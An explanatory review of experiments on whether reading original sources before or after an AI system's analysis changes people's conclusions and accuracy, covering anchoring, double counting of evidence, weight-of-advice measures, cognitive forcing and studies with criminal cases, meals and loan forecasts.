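# Reading the sources before or after the AI's analysis: effects on human judgement

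## What source-first means and how its effect is measured

People who use an AI system to research a question can start with the original material, start with the system's analysis of it, or skip the original altogether. Researchers in psychology, computer science and medicine have run experiments to test whether this choice changes what people conclude and how often they are right.

A researcher who has to decide from twenty papers whether a drug prevents migraines works source-first if she reads the papers before opening the AI system's analysis of them. She works AI-first if she starts with the analysis, so that she already knows its verdict when she reads the papers. A screen that shows the analysis in large type at the top and puts the papers behind a row of links is also AI-first, even though she is free to click the links first. She could also decide from the analysis alone, without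 opening the papers.

The source is the original material a judgement is about, before anyone has interpreted it for that purpose. For this researcher it is the twenty papers, but for a statistician re-checking one of the trials it would be the patient data behind the paper. AI analysis is anything an AI system produces about the source. A summary condenses the source, for example by reporting that fourteen of the twenty trials found fewer attacks. A recommendation is a conclusion for the reader to adopt, such as that the drug works. An explanation gives grounds for a conclusion, such as that the largest trials agree and the negative ones were short.

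Many AI products deliver all of these in one paragraph, but an experimenter can present them separately. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether a house would sell at a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, which were the source. One group also saw a model's predicted price class and the evidence for it. Another group saw that evidence without the prediction, and the rest saw the evidence for and against all three price classes, also without a prediction.

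### Order, commitment and availability

Reading order is only one of the things that can differ between a source-first arrangement and its alternatives. An experiment can also vary prior commitment, which means recording one's own judgement before the AI analysis appears, and it can vary whether people get the source at all. With the migraine papers, the three experiments would look like this:

| What varies | One group | The other group | What stays the same |
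|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order | Reads the papers, then the AI analysis | Reads the AI analysis, then the papers | Everyone reads everything and gives one verdict at the end |
| Prior commitment | Reads the papers, writes down a verdict, then reads the AI analysis | Reads the papers, then the AI analysis, with no verdict in between | The material and its order |
| Availability of the source | Gets the AI analysis and the papers | Gets the AI analysis only | The AI analysis |

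A result for one row does not establish the others. Suppose people who write down a verdict first are better at resisting wrong AI analysis. They may have read the papers more carefully because a verdict was due, or they may dislike reversing a written verdict. Either way, the result doesn't show what happens to someone who reads the papers first and writes nothing. An experiment on order cannot measure what people lose when they never see the papers, because both of its groups see them. Giving people access to the papers also doesn't guarantee that they open them.

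Le and colleagues define a "human-first" workflow as one in which people must make a provisional decision before they get any AI recommendation, so a comparison with AI-first work changes both the order and whether people commit to a decision first. They also describe several designs from earlier research on cognitive forcing, which uses interface features meant to make people think before they accept advice. In one design, people decide, see the recommendation and may then update their answer. In another, they wait 30 seconds for the recommendation to appear, and in a third, they see it only if they ask. The waiting design gives people time with the case but records no judgement. If it worked as well as the updating design, that would suggest the time matters more than the commitment.

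Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came close to varying only the reading order. Their 278 participants each read descriptions of Amazon products. After each description, some read an AI summary of customer reviews and then a set of reviews, while others read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product after the description and again after each of the two texts. Because both groups read both kinds of text and gave the same number of ratings, order is the natural explanation for any difference in their final ratings. One possible mechanism is anchoring, in which the first value or opinion a person encounters influences their later judgement. But because everyone gave a rating straight after the first text, the experiment cannot show how order affects people who make no judgement until they have read everything.

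Experiments on AI advice often have participants commit to an answer first, so that researchers can measure whether the advice changes it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor on their own first guess, and they note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI gets involved. The results of most experiments in the review may therefore not carry over to someone who reads an AI summary before forming a view.

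### How far people move

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure influence by the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the migraine researcher reads the papers and estimates a 40% chance that the drug works. The AI analysis gives an estimate of 80%, and she revises hers to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 would mean she had not moved, and a value of 1 would mean she had adopted the AI's estimate. If she had dropped to 30%, the value would be −0.25, because she would have moved away from the AI's estimate.

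The formula needs a first estimate, and it can give extreme or undefined values when that estimate is close to the advice. If she starts at 78% and ends at 70%, the weight of advice is −8/2, or −4, although her estimate moved by only 8 percentage points. If she starts at exactly 80%, the same as the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore clip extreme values, usually at a magnitude of 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, clipped at 5 instead, to keep the cases in which people became more certain than the advice.

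They also found that people often did not change their answers at all. Across their four main tasks, participants changed between 34% and 54.5% of their responses. This makes an average harder to interpret, because a mean weight of advice of 0.25 could come from a group in which everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from one in which a quarter of the people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it.

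A yes-or-no answer can't move partway towards the AI's, so for such tasks researchers often measure the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Simple agreement is a poorer measure. If the researcher already believed that the drug works and the AI analysis agrees, her final "yes" is no evidence that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about every case in which the first decision and the advice coincide.

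Measuring agreement can also miss the AI's influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranged possible treatments on a grid by fluid volume and dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some participants who received poor advice chose a treatment one space away from the AI's recommendation, which helped to preserve the quality of their decisions. Counting only exact matches would classify these participants as having ignored the AI.

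### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Unlike these measures, overreliance and underreliance depend on whether the advice was correct. Overreliance is accepting AI analysis when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the house-price experiment, where the model was wrong on half of the questions, people who saw its prediction gave the same answer as the model on 73.9% of the questions it got wrong and a different answer on 17.8% of those it got right. Le and colleagues measured less overreliance (53.3%) and somewhat more underreliance (24.4%) among people who saw no prediction but had wider evidence, covering all three prices.

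Percentages like these are hard to compare across papers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance of 1.7%, but it counts only cases where people were right at first and then adopted a wrong AI answer. The house-price figure also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that studies disagree about including such people. If someone was wrong alone, received the same wrong advice and stayed wrong, 10 of their 22 studies would count that as overreliance and another 10 would exclude it.

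Conditional accuracy avoids the quarrel. It is a person's accuracy reported separately for the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong, and it requires no first answer. The two figures also determine overall accuracy. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people are right with frequency a when it is right and b when it is wrong, then

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

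In a yes-or-no task, a is the rate at which people accept correct advice, and b is the rate at which they reject wrong advice. With more than two possible answers, b can be lower than the rejection rate, because a person may reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

A hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues shows why overall accuracy is not enough. An AI system is right 70% of the time, and people follow it half of the time, without being able to tell good advice from bad. They get 50% of their decisions right. One change to the interface makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. A different change makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but b is 100% after the first change, because people catch every error the AI makes, and 0% after the second, because they catch none.

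Real data can behave in a similar way. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the technical specifications separately, with a written explanation for each conclusion. The fuller display raised a from 67.8% to 77.4% and lowered b from 43.8% to 35.4%. The formula gives the overall result:

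- advice only: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%
- fuller display: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

The last column shows that the fuller display was an improvement with this AI system, which was right three times out of four. With a less accurate system, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, and at some value of p they cancel out. The loss is less certain than the gain. A test across all four versions of the display found no detectable difference on the cases where the AI was wrong, although the narrower comparison, with and without the separate conclusions, found a drop in b from 41.9% to 35.8%.

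The displays mostly changed how often people followed the AI, which is separate from how well they chose when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the losses from each. It compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker who sides with the AI just as often when the person and the AI disagree, but always in the cases where the AI offers the most improvement over the person's own judgement. The person's loss relative to this ideal is a failure of discrimination, while any loss the ideal decision-maker still incurs at that rate comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an arrangement that brings people into contact with the source improves their discrimination or only makes them follow the AI less.

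A difference in conclusions doesn't by itself show which reading order led to better judgement. If researchers who read the migraine papers first decide that the drug fails, and those who began with the AI analysis decide that it works, the order has made a difference. Which group did better depends on whether the drug works, and that has to be known independently. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts had settled the right answers beforehand. In the Amazon experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how people felt about a dog leash or a camera and how likely they were to buy it. Those measures have no right answer, so the data can show that order influenced people but not that it improved their judgement.

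Independence from the AI can lower accuracy. Participants in the study by Mishra and colleagues had the photographs, specifications and asking price in front of them on every trial, and they went against the AI in 30.5% of trials. They corrected an AI error in 9.7% of trials and overruled correct advice in 20.8%. They would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

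## Why the order might matter

The order of reading would make no difference to a perfectly rational reader. Such a reader gives each possibility a probability, and when she learns something new, she drops the possibilities it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 100% again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this rule, called conditionalization, as a core norm of rational belief. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves that updating on two pieces of evidence gives the same result in either order.

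The paper also gives an everyday example of how people differ from this ideal. Someone who hears that Alice is sick and then that Bob visits her may think Bob is kind. Someone who hears about the visit first may think less of him, because it sounds as if the visit made her ill.

The proof assumes that the reader ends up with the same evidence either way. If the migraine researcher opens the AI analysis first and then reads only five of the twenty papers, she has different evidence from a colleague who read all twenty. So the order can change both what people read and how they combine it.

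### What a summary adds to its source

The ideal reader's calculation is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after reading both = prior odds × strength of the papers × extra strength of the summary

The strength of the papers as evidence is how many times more probable their contents are if the drug works than if it doesn't. The summary's extra strength is the same ratio for the summary's contents, given what the papers say. If the AI system worked from the papers alone, that ratio is 1, because the summary's likely contents then depend only on the papers, so reading it second adds no evidence. The two strengths multiply to the same total if the summary is read first. For example, if the papers have a total strength of 3, a rough summary might have a strength of 2, and the papers would then contribute the remaining factor of 1.5.

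Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a case and an AI prediction cannot improve an ideal decision-maker's expected performance if she already has both. The prediction also does not help her if she has all the inputs the AI used.

But their ideal decision-maker also knows exactly how the evidence relates to the truth, which no real reader does. An AI system may have learned from other data that trials with a certain design exaggerate benefits, or it may catch a statistical error that the researcher would miss. Its analysis then gives her knowledge or skill she lacked, even though she has every paper. Real readers also leave much of the information in a source unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which unaided human decisions captured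 about 15% of the value of the available information, and the AI's predictions captured about 65%. People who saw those predictions captured only about 30%, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the migraine researcher starts with even odds that the drug works, and the papers favour it 3 to 1. Reading them should move her to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If she then reads a summary of those papers and treats it as independent evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.

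Here the mistake only makes her too confident, but it can also reverse her conclusion. If she had started at 4 to 1 against the drug, counting the papers once would have brought her to 3 to 4 in favour, or 43%, while counting them twice would have brought her to 9 to 4 in favour, or 69%.

The weight a second opinion deserves can depend heavily on whether it is independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI's flag only repeats the doctor's evidence, the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flag as independent will put it at 83.1%. Economists have found radiologists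 treating AI predictions as independent in this way.

In their model, the harm depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With little overlap, AI advice helps even someone who ignores the overlap. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes that person less accurate than she would have been alone, but a strong enough AI still helps. With high overlap, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone. When an AI summarises papers that the reader has just finished, the overlap is almost complete.

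People may also discount AI advice, which would counteract double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. At that weight, a migraine researcher who double-counted the summary would reach about 80%, much closer to the correct 75% than at full weight.

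Double counting alone doesn't make the order matter. The researcher reaches 90% whether she reads the papers or the summary first, because tripling the odds twice gives 9 to 1 in either order. An order effect needs some other cause, and there are four main candidates.

### Anchoring

Suppose the papers alone would lead the researcher to an estimate of 40%. If she first sees an AI estimate of 80%, she may adjust too little as she reads and stop at 60%. Anchoring predicts that AI-first readers end up closer to the AI's estimate than source-first readers, even when both groups read everything carefully. AI-first readers should then be more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

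However, psychologists have also found that the latest evidence can have the most influence. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe a model by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn in which people anchor on their current belief, but bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. The model predicts that the latest item will have much more influence when the evidence conflicts, and that order will have no effect when it all points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found that later items had more influence, as predicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart, and it persisted even after participants were trained on the task.

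If AI analysis works like the evidence in those experiments, reading the source first could backfire, because the AI's analysis would come last and so have more influence. Experiments with courtroom evidence suggest that the direction of the order effect may also depend on whether people judge after each item or only at the end.

One recent experiment seems to favour the first item. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, asked 289 people for eight numerical estimates, such as the length of the Nile. Some saw a number that was clearly too high or too low before reading a background text, and others saw it afterwards. The researchers measured anchoring with this index:

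index = distance from the estimate to the anchor / distance from the true value to the anchor

If the true value is 100, the anchor is 20 and someone answers 60, the index is 40/80, or 0.5. Someone who repeats the anchor scores 0, and someone who gives the true value scores 1, so lower values mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the text.

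The published statistics are inconsistent, though. The paper gives the size of the difference as 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76. Only the published figure falls within the range the researchers had predicted (0.35 to 0.55). The preregistrations, which would show what the researchers planned, are available only on request. The result deserves little weight until someone else has checked the data or repeated the experiment.

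### What complete anchoring does to a joint ranking

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, prove how much damage anchoring can do in an extreme case. An algorithm ranks a set of options and passes the top few to a person, who picks one. The person cannot choose anything that the algorithm left out. Both make mistakes, and a ranking becomes less probable the more pairs it puts in the wrong order:

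probability of a ranking ∝ exp(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

If a person and an equally accurate algorithm rank the options independently, and the algorithm passes exactly two options to the person, together they are always more likely to pick the best option than either is alone. The algorithm removes some options that the person would have wrongly chosen, and the person corrects some of the algorithm's mistakes about which of the two remaining options is better.

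To model anchoring, the researchers replace the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the person's formula with a weighted average:

(1 − w) × pairs that differ from the true order + w × pairs that differ from the algorithm's order

With w = 0 the person ranks independently, and with w = 1 she treats the algorithm's list as the truth. They prove that with w = 1 the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is and however many options the algorithm passes on. With three options, two of them passed on, and φ = 1 for both rankers, the model gives these chances of picking the best option:

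- the person alone or the algorithm alone: 66.5%
- both together, ranking independently: 69.3%
- both together, with the person completely anchored: 55.2%

Complete anchoring (w = 1) is a very strict assumption, because the person contributes no knowledge of her own, only random errors in copying the algorithm's list. If she accepted its top choice, she would match its 66.5%. A researcher who has read even a few of the papers knows something that isn't in the AI's ranking, so her w would be below 1. For w below 1, Donahue and colleagues have simulations but no proof. With five options and equal accuracy, the pair could still beat both of its members if the anchoring was weak or the algorithm showed her only a few options. The theorem does not show how strongly real people anchor, or whether reading the source first would reduce w.

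### Search steered by the first hypothesis

A reader who already knows the AI's conclusion may look for different things in the source. If the AI concludes that the drug works because it reduces the number of attacks, the migraine researcher may go straight to the tables that count attacks and skim the pages on how many patients dropped out. She could then miss evidence that would have changed her mind, even though she opened every paper. The harm should therefore be greatest when the AI leaves out something important, and smaller when the source is short enough to take in at a glance.

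Reading the sources first does not entirely remove the problem, because the first paper a reader opens can also suggest a hypothesis. But it at least keeps the AI's omissions from affecting where she looks.

Advice can redirect attention even in someone with no bias towards confirming it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational decision-maker who receives AI advice and then chooses which further information is worth acquiring. In one example, she earns 30 points for correctly identifying a case in any of three serious categories and 5 points for a routine one. Without advice, she investigates only which serious category a case might belong to. When the AI raises the probability of the routine category from 62% to 70%, she starts to consider that category too and pays less attention to telling the serious ones apart. The example shows that this redirection can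 do harm, though the harm here is tiny. The average value of her decisions falls by about 0.6%, even counting the cases where the advice points the other way.

### The cost of effort

Reading takes time, and a summary that is usually right makes the source less worth reading. If reading the papers would catch every error in the summary, it is worth the effort when

probability that the summary is wrong × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of reading

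Suppose the summary is right 95% of the time, a wrong verdict would cause the researcher 20 hours of extra work, and the papers take 10 hours to read. Reading them saves one hour of extra work on average, so she is right to stop after the summary. If a wrong verdict would cause 1,000 hours of extra work, reading saves 50 on average, and she should read the papers. A source-first reader has already spent the 10 hours when she sees the summary. On this account, AI-first readers will check more when the stakes are higher and less when the AI is more reliable, and the order matters only because they read less of the source.

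What saves the reader effort can still make her decisions worse. In another example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three types:

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Not treating a patient is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient before subtracting the tests' cost of 0.244. If an AI system that makes no mistakes tells her which patients are severe, she treats those and gets 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 per patient. Treatment would harm two out of three of the others, and testing them is no longer worth its cost to her, so she leaves them all untreated. The quality of her decisions falls by 17.6%, because some low-risk patients who would have received useful treatment now get none. She is still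 better off, with 0.300 after costs instead of 0.120.

This happens even though the advice is always correct and the doctor understands it perfectly. Chen and colleagues also prove that it cannot happen when there are only two possible states, such as a drug working or not working. Their results are purely theoretical and assume that the reader knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Someone who overestimates its reliability will stop too early even in the two-state case.

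### Attachment to one's own first judgement

People may also defend a verdict because it is theirs. If the migraine researcher writes down 40% before she sees the AI's 80%, changing her answer means admitting a mistake. If she is attached to her answer, committing to it first should reduce overreliance when the AI is wrong but increase underreliance when it is right. Attachment could also work in the AI's favour if she has to record a verdict after reading its analysis but before opening the papers, because that verdict would largely be the AI's.

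In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave an estimate, saw AI advice and then gave a final estimate. Without time pressure, their first estimate had a weight of 0.57 in the final one, and the AI's advice had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets the advice's influence as anchoring, although the advice came after the first estimate. The weights also don't prove that experts were attached to their first estimates, since an expert can have good reasons to trust her own estimate a little more than the AI's.

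### Telling the mechanisms apart

If AI-first readers agree with the AI more often than source-first readers do, any of the four mechanisms could be responsible. An experimenter can learn more by logging what people read and by repeating the comparison while requiring everyone to read every paper in full.

| Mechanism | What the log would show | Order effect when everyone reads everything |
|---|---|---|
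| Anchoring | The same reading in both orders | Remains |
| Steered search | Similar total time, spent on different passages | Shrinks |
| Cost of effort | Less reading after the AI analysis | Disappears |
| Attachment | The same reading in both orders | Remains only if people commit to a verdict along the way |

To isolate attachment, the experimenter would vary only whether readers write down a verdict before seeing the AI's analysis. If those who do so perform better than the others when the AI is wrong and worse when it is right, attachment is a plausible explanation. If they perform better in both cases, having to write a verdict probably made them read more carefully. The experimenter could also show some readers a stranger's first estimate instead of their own. If a stranger's estimate of 40% reduces the AI's influence as much as their own 40% would, the apparent attachment is just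 anchoring on a number.

Double counting would show up in people's confidence. When the papers and the AI analysis both point to 75%, a reader who is only anchored has no reason to go above 75%, but one who double counts ends up at 90%. Kong and colleagues propose another test in which the same people work with two AI systems that share different amounts of evidence with them. People who correct for shared evidence give less weight to the AI with more overlap, while double counters give both the same weight. The overlap in their data was too small to show clearly whether people corrected for it. A better test would compare the weight a reader gives to a summary of papers she has just read with the weight she gives to an analysis of trials she hasn't seen.

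## Judging before or after an AI recommendation

If people are attached to their own verdicts, asking for those verdicts before showing the AI's should limit the damage from wrong advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short criminal cases. The 150 participants, all from Spain, judged a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. For each case, they read a description and seven witness statements. The statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. Other people had already rated which way each statement pointed, so every case had a right answer.

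Everyone read the testimony and then completed two steps. In one step, participants gave their own verdict (a high, medium or low probability of guilt) with no AI assessment on the screen. In the other, they saw a fictitious AI system's assessment, which was always "high" or "low", and clicked a button to confirm or modify it. Those who modified it chose from the same three levels. The groups differed only in the order of these steps. 74 people judged first, and 76 saw the AI's assessment first. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

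| Share of people who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own verdict | 66.2% (before seeing the AI) | 36.8% (after seeing the AI) |
| AI wrong: confirm or modify | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own verdict, correct in both cases | 35.1% (before seeing the AI) | 63.2% (after seeing the AI) |

The people who scored 66.2% in the top row had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment, so the 29-point gap measures how much harm that advice did. The gap could be just as large if giving a verdict first offered no protection, so it is not strong evidence for judging first.

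The bottom row has the same problem in reverse, because it compares people without advice to people with good advice. Its 35.1% is low mainly because it counts only people who got both cases right. Someone with a 66.2% chance of getting each case right would get both right about 44% of the time.

If judging first protects people from a wrong assessment, the effect should appear in the middle row. At that stage everyone had read the testimony and could see the same wrong assessment, but only one group had already given a verdict. That group did 9 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Because the groups were small, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 25 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

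It does show how easily people gave up a correct verdict. In the group that judged first, 49 people were right before they saw the AI's assessment and only 32 were right afterwards. At the confirm-or-modify step, only 10 people in this group ended up with the AI's verdict, which leaves 32 who chose "medium". In the other group, 15 ended up with the AI's verdict and 35 chose "medium". Most of the people who went wrong had therefore settled between the correct verdict and the AI's, and a count of exact agreement with the AI would have missed them.

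This result counts against the idea that people defend their first judgement, although the interface may have contributed to it. People were prompted to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made it their starting point, and their own judgement was not shown. They might have held on to their judgement more firmly if they had seen it and been asked whether they wanted to change it.

Hiding the AI's assessment after people had seen it didn't help much. In the group that saw the assessment first, 26 people were right while it was on the screen, and 28 were right when they then gave their own verdict without it.

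### The second experiment

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered version with 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico and Spain. Each person judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong about three. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements, leaving five clear ones per case. People now gave their own verdict as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100, but the confirm-or-modify step kept its three levels.

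| Testimony pointed to | AI | Average verdict before seeing the AI | Average verdict after seeing the AI | Share of the distance to the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 | 0.12 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 | 0.11 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 | 0.11 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 | 0.16 |

Wrong advice shifted verdicts by 9 or 10 points, and right advice by 2 to 4. Only the effect of wrong advice was statistically significant, at least when the researchers tested guilt and innocence separately. They concluded that correct AI support helps less than it may seem to, and that incorrect support is a critical problem because it increases human error.

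The last column suggests a simpler explanation. It shows the average shift as a share of the distance to the AI's verdict, calculated like the weight of advice, with "low" counted as 0 and "high" as 100. People gave the AI roughly the same small weight whether it was right or wrong, but right advice moved them less because they were already close to it. Consistent with this, a test that combined both kinds of testimony did find an effect of right advice (p = 0.022). Right advice could help more in harder cases, where people start further from the truth.

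The second experiment supports prior commitment no more than the first did. At the confirm-or-modify step, 31.3% of the people who had judged first were right about all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others (p = 0.77). These figures are lower than the 43.2% and 34.2% in the first experiment partly because people had to get all three cases right. The gap between the groups shrank from 9 percentage points to 1.8.

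Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, the AI then give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settle any disagreement. Their data suggest that the first two steps alone would achieve little, and their experiments did not test the third.

They also did not report how well people who judged first did at the confirm-or-modify step when the AI was right. Even if judging first had reduced the harm from wrong advice, readers could not tell how much it reduced the benefit of correct advice.

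### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing, one of which had people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. They had about ten options at each step.

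Participants had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient on the plate and suggested replacing the second most carbohydrate-rich one. Participants could have spotted the omission by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

There were six conditions, and each participant worked with a random selection of two from a slightly larger set:

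- no AI
- the AI's suggestion with an explanation, shown immediately
- the same, with a note of the AI's confidence when it was uncertain
- the suggestion and explanation only after the participant had answered, with a chance to update the answer
- the suggestion and explanation after a 30-second wait
- the suggestion and explanation only if the participant clicked to see them

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two conditions with immediate advice and compared them with the three forcing designs, also pooled. The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two, using the formula for overall accuracy with p = 0.75. It is approximate because the published averages come from separate statistical models.

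| Questions | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. Which approach leads to higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 66% with immediate advice and 63% with cognitive forcing. With an AI that was right half the time, it would be 40% with immediate advice and 47% with cognitive forcing.

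Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI (27% against 49%). Participants could see the photograph in every condition, so having the source on the screen was not enough to make them check it.

The results were weaker for the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. Forcing raised accuracy from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was too small to distinguish from chance.

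The published figures for this experiment pool the results of judging first, waiting for advice and asking for it. They therefore don't establish that people do better if they judge before seeing wrong advice, although Agudo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for that. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, though each design had only part of the data. The improvement may have come entirely from extra time with the photograph, not from recording an answer.

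Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to split participants into a high and a low half on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the complete answer from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to about 6% in the low half. Only the increase in the high half was statistically significant. They therefore warn that such designs could widen the gap between people who like thinking hard and people who don't.

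The evidence for that warning is thin. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the two groups differ. Both halves got significantly better at picking the ingredient to remove, and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The high half also had more room to reduce its overreliance, since with immediate advice it followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low half.

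People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform worse in the conditions they liked and trusted more. A company that chose its interface by user preference could easily pick the one in which users catch the fewest AI errors.

### Forecasts with real outcomes

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained statistical models on real records rather than inventing an AI and deciding where it would fail. They compared people's forecasts with what had happened. In March 2019 they asked 1,156 people how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or to miss a court date if released before trial. They asked 732 people how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases from brief profiles, which listed facts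 such as the defendant's age and prior arrests or the borrower's income and credit score.

One group saw the profile and the model's estimate together. Another group made an estimate from the profile, then saw the model's estimate and made a second one. Green and Chen scored every answer with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

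Someone who is certain and right scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People with the profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the profile and the model's estimate together | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who estimated first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who estimated first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
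| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

This allows a fair comparison between final answers, unlike the top row of the first Agudo experiment. People who had estimated first did better with defendants (p = 0.041) and loans (p = 0.019). The differences were tiny, at 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations, and people still did worse than the model.

The first estimates were surprisingly good. People made them without seeing the model's estimate for the case, yet they scored far above the group that never saw the model and almost as high as the group that was shown its estimate. Green and Chen think that seeing the model's estimates for earlier cases had trained people to judge later ones. If so, someone who uses an AI for a single question would miss most of the benefit.

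People may simply have learned from the model how common bad outcomes were. Of the 300 defendants, 32.3% were rearrested or missed court. Someone who answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would score about 0.781, the same as the best group. For loans, where 26% of borrowers defaulted, answering 30% every time would score about 0.806, higher than the group that saw the profile and the model's estimate together.

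Estimating first did not make people better at telling when to trust the model. They did not rely on it more in either task when its estimate was more accurate. Across the different ways of presenting the model, average scores were higher where people matched its estimate more often. This makes sense when the model forecasts better than people do, but it suggests that estimating first probably helped by bringing people closer to the model. If the purpose of estimating first is to keep people independent, it should do the opposite.

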